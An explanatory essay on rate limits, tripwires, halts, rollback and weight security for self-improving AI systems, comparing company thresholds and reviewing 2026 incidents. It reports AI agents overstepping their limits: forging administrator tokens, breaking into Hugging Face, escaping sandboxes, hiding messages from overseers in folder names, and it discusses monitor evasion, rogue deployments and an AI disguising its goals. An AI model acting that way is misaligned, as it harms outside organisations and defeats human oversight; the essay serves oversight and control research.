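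Operators don't always keep a rate trip. In *Request for Technical Specifications Change*, the operator of the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois asked to delete the trip on a rapid fall in power, citing an approved method for analysing what happens when a control rod drops. The operator had to make that case to a regulator, but an AI developer can usually change its own limit. A limit can also be set wrongly. In 2018, a University of Florida reactor had an emergency-shutdown setting above the level its licence allowed, according to the incident list kept by TRTR, an association of research reactors.

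Stock exchanges use a cruder tripwire, called a circuit breaker. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally pauses trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020. Because the baseline resets every day, ten successive daily falls of 6% would take 46% off the index without a halt. China introduced limits of 5% and 7% in January 2016. The market hit both on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended the scheme. A common explanation is that sellers rushed to get out before the approaching halt.

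In *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, Manheim (2018) calls the circuit breaker a purely heuristic barrier, because its limit isn't derived from how the market works. He contrasts it with a rule for self-driving cars that keeps each car far enough behind the car ahead to stop in time. Engineers can prove that cars following the rule won't collide, because they know how hard a car can brake.

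A reactor is more like the car than the market, because engineers can measure its power as a single quantity, predict how it will grow, and calculate a safe limit. A self-modifying system has no agreed measure of change and no known danger level, so its limit is a rule of thumb, like the market's. Unlike a reactor, the system may also adapt to its limit, as traders do, for example by splitting a large change into small ones. But a market halt only has to give people time to think, whereas a tripwire may have to stop a system that nobody should ever restart.

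### Phasing changes in

One way to avoid sudden jumps is to make every change take effect gradually. Bukatin proposes running a new component on a slow clock at first and speeding it up as confidence grows, or adding it to only a few copies of a system before it spreads to the rest. He would keep some older copies running unchanged indefinitely, and these could also serve as the fixed version for measuring drift. For neural systems, he suggests weakening a new component's outputs, or starting its connections at small weights and letting them grow. The essay is a sketch of a research programme and includes no experiments on these methods.

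Phasing in a new version lets the builder limit the rate of change by choosing how quickly the version's share of the work doubles. If the new version handles 1% of the work on its first day and its share doubles daily, it takes a week to reach all of it, however abrupt the change in the code. Suppose the system does 10,000 tasks a day and the new version has a fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks. The fault will probably have appeared by the end of the fourth day, when the new version is handling 8% of the work, and a monitor that detects it can stop the rollout then.

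Small steps in the weights don't guarantee small steps in behaviour. Take the program that scores solutions and picks the better one, and suppose it moves gradually from `quality` to `-quality`. When the new part has a weight of a, the score is

(1 − a) × quality + a × (−quality) = (1 − 2a) × quality

The program keeps choosing the better solution until a reaches one half. Just past that point, it chooses the worse solution every time. A monitor of the program's choices would detect nothing for the first half of the transition, then a complete reversal. If the builder instead gave the reversed version 1% of the work, about 1% of the choices would be wrong from the start, and a monitor could detect them.

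A new version that handles only 1% of the tasks can still delete a database or send its own files elsewhere on its first task. New versions therefore need fewer permissions as well as less work, and permission to take irreversible actions should come last.

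## Rate limits on a whole laboratory's AI development

AI companies in 2026 worry about a feedback loop in which a company's models help build their successors. A tripwire on one agent's files would miss this loop, so the tripwire needs to track how fast the whole company is progressing.

People still take part in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, sets the goal of an automated AI researcher, along with ways for people to stay involved in the self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". The three companies below have each published a threshold meant to indicate when such self-improvement is getting close.

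### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. Critical means fully automated AI research, and either of two signs is enough. The first is an agent that is better than people at the job of a research scientist. The second is a rate of progress at which the model causes an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

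At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The length of the halt depends on how quickly the company can write and meet its own standard. The cybersecurity category has nearly the same wording. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity and described stronger safeguards for releasing it. OpenAI did pause some training that summer, but the rating led to a release with stronger safeguards.

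These levels date from April 2025 and may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, early evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its internal research.

Anthropic sets a lower threshold, a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and counts only acceleration that AI has caused. In its July 2026 system card (a developer's safety report) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross this threshold and was "not close to substituting" for its research staff.

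Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives no numerical threshold for the pace of AI development. Its first level applies when a model has been used to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The second applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Both levels call for better protection of the weights and a review before the company releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use. Neither requires a halt, since the framework exempts further development from that review. Google DeepMind may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models.

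| Threshold | Baseline | Multiple | Period | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Its researchers' work in 2024 | None, but an assistant's worth of help for each | None | More security |
| OpenAI, Critical (the rate test) | Progress in 2024 | Five | Several months | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Only AI-caused gains count | Two | Sustained | Risk reports, with no automatic halt since February 2026 |
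| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Historical rates | "Substantially" | None | More security, and a review before some uses |
| Google DeepMind, automation | A Google research team | Full automation at similar cost | None | Still more security, and the same review |

Like Karnofsky's tripwire capabilities, all of these depend on people to take the measurement and act on it.

### Eight times the code, less than twice the progress

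Some of the companies' own figures look far higher than a doubling. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. OpenAI says its agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", under human supervision, at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February.

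All this can be true while progress runs at less than twice its old speed. If AI speeds up a fraction p of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − p) + p/s )

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If Claude did its 26% of the research instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, and the whole would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI would have to do half the work instantly to double the speed. Likewise, if writing code once took 30% of a project's time, doing it eight times as fast makes the whole project about 1.36 times as fast. Writing code would have to have taken 57% of the time for the project to go twice as fast.

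The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. At OpenAI, agents may also do work that nobody would have assigned to a researcher, which adds more to the days worked than to progress.

By the same formula, the share of work done by AI is a poor quantity to limit. Anthropic's index doubled more than four times in six months, but it has room for fewer than two more doublings before it reaches 100%, so its growth has to slow. The possible speed-up, however, climbs steeply as the index nears 100%. When AI does 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% caps the speed-up at ten times, and at 99% the cap is a hundred times. The rise from 90% to 99% could therefore matter more than the entire rise to 90%, so a monitor would do better to track how much of the work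 people still have to do.

One outside measurement comes close to Anthropic's limit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a finding by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. This is consistent with the system card, which was about an earlier model and a sustained doubling. But the measurement is so close to the limit that a modest error could change whether the company is found to be over it.

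### More chips or more AI

All three companies ask whether AI caused the acceleration, which can't be determined from a graph of progress. A company might buy many more chips and find its models improving 2.4 times as fast as before. If the chips alone would have made progress 1.5 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of 1.6, which is below Anthropic's limit. If the chips alone would have made it only 1.2 times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of 2.0, and the company has reached the limit. Some gains can't be credited to computing or AI separately. When a model rewrites the training software so that the same chips do twice the work, the company gets more computing because of AI.

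The company could settle part of this by withholding AI help from randomly chosen projects and comparing how fast they advance with the rest. But it would get less done on those projects, and they would still rely on tools and findings that AI had helped produce earlier.

The cause of a speedup matters if the limit is meant to prevent a runaway loop, because a spending spree on chips ends when the money runs out, whereas an AI that is better at research can help build one that is better still. If the limit is meant to give people time to test each model properly before the next arrives, the cause doesn't matter, since they have equally little time either way. A company could reasonably keep both a limit on total speed, so that its reviewers can keep up, and a stricter limit on the part of that speed due to AI.

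### Three to six generations before the alarm

OpenAI calls its fivefold test a lagging indicator. If each model generation took four weeks, OpenAI would produce three generations during three months of confirmation and six during six months. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calculates that about three years' worth of progress would accumulate before the test triggers, the amount a fivefold pace produces in seven months. It adds that the framework doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to match one release against another, or specify how long "several months" is.

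The calculation leaves out OpenAI's other sign, the superhuman research agent, which should appear first. But somebody would have to recognise it, and no test obviously settles whether an agent is a better research scientist than any human. Anthropic's lower multiple helps more reliably, because six months at double speed contain one year of ordinary progress, compared with two and a half years at OpenAI's fivefold pace.

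The essay's own remedy is to halt when a model reaches a time horizon of two months, as measured by METR and judged by an independent body. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Evaluators could measure this before the acceleration happens, but they would need many tasks that each take an expert two months, and people to establish how long those tasks take.

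OpenAI has since proposed another early measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for industry-wide capability thresholds based on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = 2^( −(1/N) × Σ log₂ pᵢ )

Here N is the number of pieces of text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that gave every piece a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity is better. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first set of criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

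A company can compute perplexity on every version it trains, so the rate at which perplexity falls could also show how fast its models are improving, but this measure has serious faults. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI published for its own models, because it measured perplexity on internal code. OpenAI's proposal also limits how capable a model may be, so a company that had its safeguards ready could pass two thresholds in a month.

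### Companies that grade themselves

Most of the people who decide whether a company has passed its limit work for that company. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees them. The same critical essay notes that in the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude leads. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds the latest version an improvement but objects that the framework relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

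Google DeepMind has a fair argument that its own experience of acceleration is good evidence. Outsiders may work harder than the company at getting a model to help with a cyberattack, but they are unlikely to put more effort into AI research. This justifies using the company's data, but not letting the company alone interpret them, since the answer may oblige it to stop.

Outsiders have already disagreed with a company about which risk level its models had reached. In July 2026, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the Hugging Face attack appeared to put OpenAI's models at the Critical level, at which the company had pledged to pause. OpenAI didn't assign that level to any model until September, when it assigned it to Astra, which was not the model behind the attack. Embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's, could narrow such disputes, and Anthropic has begun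 working with some.

### A promise with a condition attached

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but its February 2026 policy dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to the unsigned web chronicle *What's Happening Now*, the policy instead commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, but leaves it much less constrained than before.

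In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that he believes careful developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. In June the company had floated a joint slowdown, modelled loosely on missile treaties, that would require the leading laboratories to take part and give credible evidence that they had slowed.

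The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down" and that Amodei wanted to go full speed ahead. Limiting the pause to a company with a comfortable lead also makes it least likely to apply in a close race, when the pressure to skip precautions is greatest. Anthropic's argument against a lone pause may still be right about the world as a whole, but it does not make the company's own models safer when they pass a threshold.

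### Fourteen days between generations

Amodei's essay also proposes a speed limit that doesn't require measuring progress: a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days and compares the wait to a reactor's control rod. Anthropic is voluntarily trying out a 14-day wait. Separately, it has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

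The wait sets a minimum length for each cycle, so the loop could not speed up without limit. If each generation needs the full help of the one before, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly short. He supposes that a takeoff would run through six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would lengthen it by only 84 days, while the proposed law would lengthen it by roughly a year to a year and a half.

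Other critics oppose any such takeoff. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control.

Even a long wait doesn't limit how much each new model can improve on the last, so one generation could bring a very large jump. The previous model also continues doing research while the new one sits idle. Anthropic's rule covers only a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", so someone has to decide which models do. A company would never have to wait if it released many small upgrades that were each judged not to be an advance.

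## Freezing the computation and restarting it

A limit on self-modification has no effect unless exceeding it stops something. Punoxysm wanted a failsafe to freeze all computation at that point. One command can do this on a single computer, but an AI system in 2026 may run on thousands of machines and may have started work on others that its builders don't own.

### Stopping every part

An operating system can suspend a program, which then keeps its memory but gets no processor time. On Linux a program cannot block the stop signal, but stopping it doesn't stop the other programs it has started. Builders therefore put the system and everything it launches into one group and freeze the group. They can also run the system in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. The host software can pause the whole simulated computer, including programs nobody knew about. Babcock, Kramár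 and Yampolskiy (2016) warned in *The AGI Containment Problem* that people kept finding bugs that let a program in a virtual machine reach its host. Graphics chips, which do most of the computing in modern AI, were a particular weakness because they shared memory with the host and lacked the usual protections.

If the system runs on many machines, the builder also needs their snapshots to be consistent with each other. Suppose a coordinator sends a job to a worker. If the coordinator's snapshot dates from before it sent the job and the worker's from after it finished, the restored system will do the job twice. The job will be lost if the coordinator's snapshot was taken after sending it and the worker's before receiving it. Training programs avoid this by saving between steps, when every machine has finished the same update.

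Agents have no common step at which to save them all, but a method that Chandy and Lamport published in 1985 can save their combined state without one. One machine saves its state and sends a marker down every connection. When another machine receives its first marker, it saves its own state and sends markers down its own connections. It then records whatever arrives on each other connection until a marker arrives there too. Together, the saved states and recorded messages describe a state the system could have been in. The method works only if every machine follows it, so an emergency halt shouldn't wait for it. Builders can take matching snapshots on a schedule and make the halt immediate.

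Cutting the network stops the system from sending anything more, but a stolen password or access token still works from any other machine. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents stole the key that an internal package server used to sign its access tokens, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found the key in a readable part of the server's storage and signed themselves a new administrator token. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to replace the key, because revoking every existing token would not have stopped the agents from signing new ones. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used to exchange messages.

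A halted system can also restart by itself. Many computing clusters automatically replace a program that dies, and a timer on another machine can start a fresh copy overnight, so the builder has to stop the schedulers first. The builder then needs a list of every running copy. OpenAI's staff had reported that all work on the model family behind the attack was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more little-used version. During the attack, agents had run commands in a container rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and OpenAI had no direct way to pause that container.

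### Locking, suspending or shutting down

The staged limits of 2001 used more than one kind of halt, and the differences matter when something has already gone wrong.

| Response | What stops | What survives | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop self-modification only | Changes to code, weights, prompts, tools and lasting memory | Everything, and useful work continues | A harmful change already in effect keeps acting |
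| Suspend everything | All programs, with their memory intact | The full state, including half-finished reasoning | Outside tasks stop midway, and the machines stay occupied |
| Shut down | All programs | Only what somebody saved | Evidence in working memory disappears |

If an alarm is triggered by the number of edits and nothing else looks wrong, it makes sense to stop only self-modification, since most such alarms will be false and this response disrupts the system least. If the system may be doing harm, suspension is better. A shutdown makes sense when the builder no longer trusts the software that does the suspending. On 9 July an OpenAI agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox, and an agent in that position might be able to undo a pause ordered from the same machine.

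Stopping can do damage too. An agent halted while moving customer records between two databases may leave half of them in each. Before giving an agent such a task, the builder should decide where it can safely stop and who would finish the job by hand.

### Permission that runs out

A stop command may never arrive because the network is down, the monitor has crashed or the system has disabled the monitor. Renewable permission stops the system without a command. The system may run only while it holds a permission that soon expires, and the monitor renews the permission as long as its readings stay within the limits. If the renewals stop, the permission expires and the system stops.

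Suppose the permission lasts 60 seconds and the monitor renews it every ten. The system can then run for at most 60 seconds after the monitor fails, and a few lost messages don't cause a halt. A five-second permission would stop the system sooner, but brief network faults would also halt it. The system must not be able to issue the permission or set the clock that times it. The monitor must also stop renewing the permission when its readings stop arriving, or it will keep renewing indefinitely with no data on the system.

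OpenAI's *Control Room*, announced on 9 November 2026, is a large system of this kind. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each research job gets an identification number. A job that uses agents also needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe to run. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If Control Room is down, the job cannot continue. OpenAI put the check in that software because researchers constantly change the code of their jobs, while all the jobs use the same few programs to run models.

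Control Room stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The delay exists because the software reuses recent answers to cope with the volume of requests, and OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay. In 35 seconds, a thousand agents each writing 50 tokens a second would produce 1.75 million tokens. A script that an agent has already started on another machine can also keep running without further output from the model, so a full freeze has to stop those programs as well.

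Running a model outside Control Room bypasses its permission check. The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* states that OpenAI continually checks for such models. At launch, refusal by default applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

OpenAI has applied a similar default to its staff. Under a rule it described in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the staff on call are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the hour these two steps can take, a rate of change that doubles every ten minutes would grow 64-fold. OpenAI has also been working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers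 the alert. According to The Insider, the model that monitors each frontier training run can now order Control Room to stop the run without waiting for a person.

Permission could also be built into the hardware. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Such chips might still stop a system that had taken over its software controls, but the think tank says existing versions need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

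### The flight recorder

Before anyone restarts a halted system, investigators have to work out what happened. For that they need the contents of working memory, the files and weights, the prompts and tool results, the open network connections, the log of recent changes and the monitor's own readings. Saved files helped solve the Hugging Face case. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same attack.

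A snapshot records only one moment, and a system might have hidden something before then. Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder" that would let investigators reconstruct any moment in an AI's history. If the hardware is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same results, the recorder only has to store each outside input, including changes to the source code, and the exact clock tick when it arrived. Replaying the record from the beginning recreates every later state.

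Investigators could use a flight recorder to replay the AI's whole life and confirm that nothing except the recorded inputs had influenced it. Yudkowsky thought it mattered more that they could also search the AI's past for deception. An AI that turned against its makers might decide to disguise its goals and look normal from then on, but investigators would have unlimited time to look for the moment when it made that decision. They could also examine the old states with each new analysis tool, so the disguise would have to defeat every tool that people might ever invent.

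The recorder has to start with the first version that can read its own code, and it has to capture incoming data before the AI can alter it. It should write to storage that nobody, including the staff, can change afterwards. Investigators also need tools that the AI had no part in making.

Checking a three-year-old AI from the beginning takes as much computing as the AI has used in those three years. Snapshots reduce this, because investigators can start from the last one before the moment they want to examine. With weekly snapshots, reaching that moment takes at most a week's worth of the AI's computing, and half a week's on average. Even without a recorder, weekly snapshots would force a deceptive AI to hide its plans from future tools, though the snapshots might not capture the moment when it formed them. Yudkowsky expected that only very large projects could afford the full version.

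Storage is a smaller obstacle today than exact replay. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so hourly snapshots for a year would fill about 17.5 petabytes, which a large AI company could afford. But parallel chips may add numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 comes to 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 comes to 1. Tiny rounding differences can eventually change which word a model writes. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted all randomness to come from a recorded starting number, and none from the timing of parallel operations.

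The builder of an agent can avoid much of the problem by recording every model reply and tool result, then feeding them back to the harness in order. This replay reproduces what the agent did without running the model again, so it also works with a rented model. It can't show what the agent would have done if one input had been different.

Yudkowsky's less demanding alternative was a "poor man's flight recorder", which an AI would help to build while its goals were still sound. It would continuously write a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to a record that the AI couldn't alter. It would work only if the AI's wish to hide something was recorded in the summary before the hiding began, and people could recognise it there. The written reasoning of current models offers something similar, and the same conditions apply. OpenAI says its present monitor, which reads that reasoning, would have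 alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company made this claim in hindsight, after greatly expanding the monitor in the wake of the attack.

### What rollback leaves behind

Once investigators have found the fault, they can roll the system back to an earlier snapshot. The snapshot has to include the source code and, as Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness*, the skills, memory and cached data that the agent has built up. Otherwise the restored agent reads notes left by the later version and may repeat the same changes.

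A habit stored in the weights can also survive a rollback. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package server that its agents had turned into a message board by leaving files for one another. Within days, agents had made a new board by hiding messages in folder names. Their model had been in training while the old board existed. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model learned the habit during that training.

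Rollback also can't undo the system's effects on the outside world. Wei and colleagues give the examples of an injury caused by a robot and a patient who misses the window for effective treatment. OpenAI's agents had copied four private code repositories from Hugging Face, and restoring an earlier snapshot of OpenAI's systems could not undo that. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

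Recommended safeguards include permissions that expire, approval for consequential actions, and limits on spending or physical force. Such limits cap the harm that can build up before a halt. If an agent can spend $500 a day and nobody notices a fault for nine days, it can waste at most $4,500. A builder who expects slow detection therefore needs lower limits on irreversible actions.

### Deciding to restart

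Before the first halt, the builder should decide who may approve a restart, and should choose somebody outside the team whose work has stopped. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would specify who can pause work after an incident and who can approve resuming it.

The person who decides whether to restart the system needs to know which changes passed the limit, what caused them, and whether the same thing has happened in other copies. They can't call a burst of edits a false alarm until they know what caused it.

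OpenAI's experience in early July shows how a restart can fail when the people in charge don't fully understand what went wrong. On 5 July the company took the package server offline after finding that agents had gained administrator control. It withdrew the credentials they had used and blocked the flaw they had exploited. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and the cybersecurity evaluations resumed the next day. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the server came back, agents reached the public internet through it again. The leaders responsible for OpenAI's response did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered.

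The latest snapshot is often the wrong one to restore. If a system halts at its 50,000th change and the harmful trend began at the 46,000th, a snapshot from the 49,900th already contains the problem. The builder should restore a version from before the first suspect change or, if nobody can identify that change, the last version that people reviewed. Running the restored version in isolation on the same inputs will show whether it goes wrong again.

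Changes that queue up during the halt are another danger. OpenAI described an example from its ordinary service to customers. An automatic safeguard had paused some scheduling operations, but other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took several model servers out of service, causing about 30 minutes of disruption. A self-modifying system could restart with hundreds of queued edits written for a version that no longer exists, so the builder should discard the queue and have the system propose its changes again.

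The limit should normally stay the same through a restart. If the halt was a false alarm, the team can propose changing the limit or the measure later, when nobody is waiting for the system to come back. A restart also shouldn't reset the count of unreviewed changes unless people have since reviewed them or the rollback has removed them.

The restored system can start with less freedom than it had before. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI once halted access to an internal model that had taken actions its users hadn't authorised. The company allowed restricted use only after it had turned the incidents into new tests, given the model more alignment training and rebuilt parts of its monitoring.

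### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses that year show how long detection can take when people make the decisions. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and 23 days after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings.

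| Halt | What stopped | What OpenAI wanted first | What restarted, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20 July | The evaluation, and by 25 July all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | Restricted environments, monitoring and a review of each job | Individual jobs, once approved |
| Two-week pause, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hardened research systems and wider monitoring | Training after two weeks, but the largest run only on 28 August |
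| From 20 September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards | Both on 1 October, after 11 days |

The two-week pause was partly about Astra, and OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

The September pause followed an incident in which a model in training exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot. The Insider reports that OpenAI's monitor caught it, but TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. A builder has to test both the monitor and the kill switch, because one can work when the other fails.

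Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites in unexpected ways*, quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, which leaves the judgement to the company. OpenAI also expected to pause again in future. It later reported in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that, among other measures, it had moved the training offline and set its strongest models to attack the new barriers. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, these models escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet through flaws that OpenAI then fixed. The company said it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

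OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had published a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

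People ordered all of these halts, mainly because of what agents had done and partly because of what Astra might be able to do. None happened because the rate of self-modification had passed a limit. A monitor that watched only the agents' own files would probably have missed the July attack, since the notes that changed their behaviour were on a shared server.

By 24 November, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced a general halt, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian report based on Axios interviews. People at the two companies were debating whether to keep future models inside the laboratory or stop training more advanced ones. OpenAI had released two new models for professional use a week earlier.

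## Securing every copy of the source and the weights

A halt stops only the copies that the system's operators control, which is why Punoxysm wanted strict control over them. A stolen copy keeps changing itself, and nothing counts the changes because the thief had no reason to take the monitor too.

To run a stolen neural network, a thief needs its weights. But if an agent rents its model through a provider's interface, a thief needs only the agent's harness and an access key, and can run the agent elsewhere until the provider cancels the key. Access keys therefore need guarding as closely as files do, including keys held by outsiders. METR (2026) disclosed a March incident in which a dashboard for coordinating agents allowed the theft of an access key. That key gave access only to public models, but evaluators may also hold keys to unreleased models and to versions without their usual safeguards.

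### Finding the copies

The first control is a list of every copy. For a large model, the list would include the weights on the machines that run it, the versions saved during training, the backups, and any copies a cloud provider or testing partner holds. Many developers also have a full copy of the source on their computers. The freeze adds more copies, and hourly snapshots for a year come to 8,760. A snapshot of a suspended machine may be the most sensitive copy, because it can include decrypted weights and live passwords from the machine's working memory.

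*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, recommends gathering all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. Companies haven't always done this. *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety group FAR.AI, mentions weights that were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expected the practice to fade.

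A list of copies covers only the ones people know about. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. A builder can look for such copies by comparing the list with measured hardware use. If 4,000 chips are busy and approved jobs account for 3,900, the builder has to find out what the other 100 are running.

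### Two people to release a copy, one to stop it

Most people who use a model never need to copy its weights. RAND proposes giving them a software interface that makes copying difficult, and reducing the number of people with direct access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the weights in enclaves, isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection, where only tested and signed code may run. Research experiments that a model writes and runs itself would run outside the enclave, on confined machines with few privileges. A builder could split a self-modifying agent the same way, with the weights inside the enclave and the frequently changing harness outside.

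Some work requires direct access to the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how an employee gets it. The employee authenticates with a physical security key and gives a reason, a second person approves the request when it is made, and the permission soon expires.

Cryptography can enforce a two-person rule without relying on a program to count approvals. Suppose the key that decrypts the weights is 1011, though real keys are much longer. The builder gives one person a random string of the same length, say 0110. The other person gets a string with a 1 wherever the key and the random string differ and a 0 everywhere else, which is 1101. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key, but comparing the two in the same way gives back 1011.

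A system that has taken over staff accounts might supply both approvals itself, so each approval should require a physical object that only a person can use. But one person, or the tripwire alone, should be able to halt the system. The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on advises organisations to consider the risk of a two-person rule where people must respond immediately.

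### Keys that only verified machines receive

Encryption makes a stolen file useless without its key, but a machine has to decrypt the weights to run them, so the key has to go somewhere. The builder can restrict where through remote attestation, in which a chip proves its identity and what software it has loaded:

1. As the chip starts, it records a fingerprint of each piece of its basic software.
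2. It signs the fingerprints with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.
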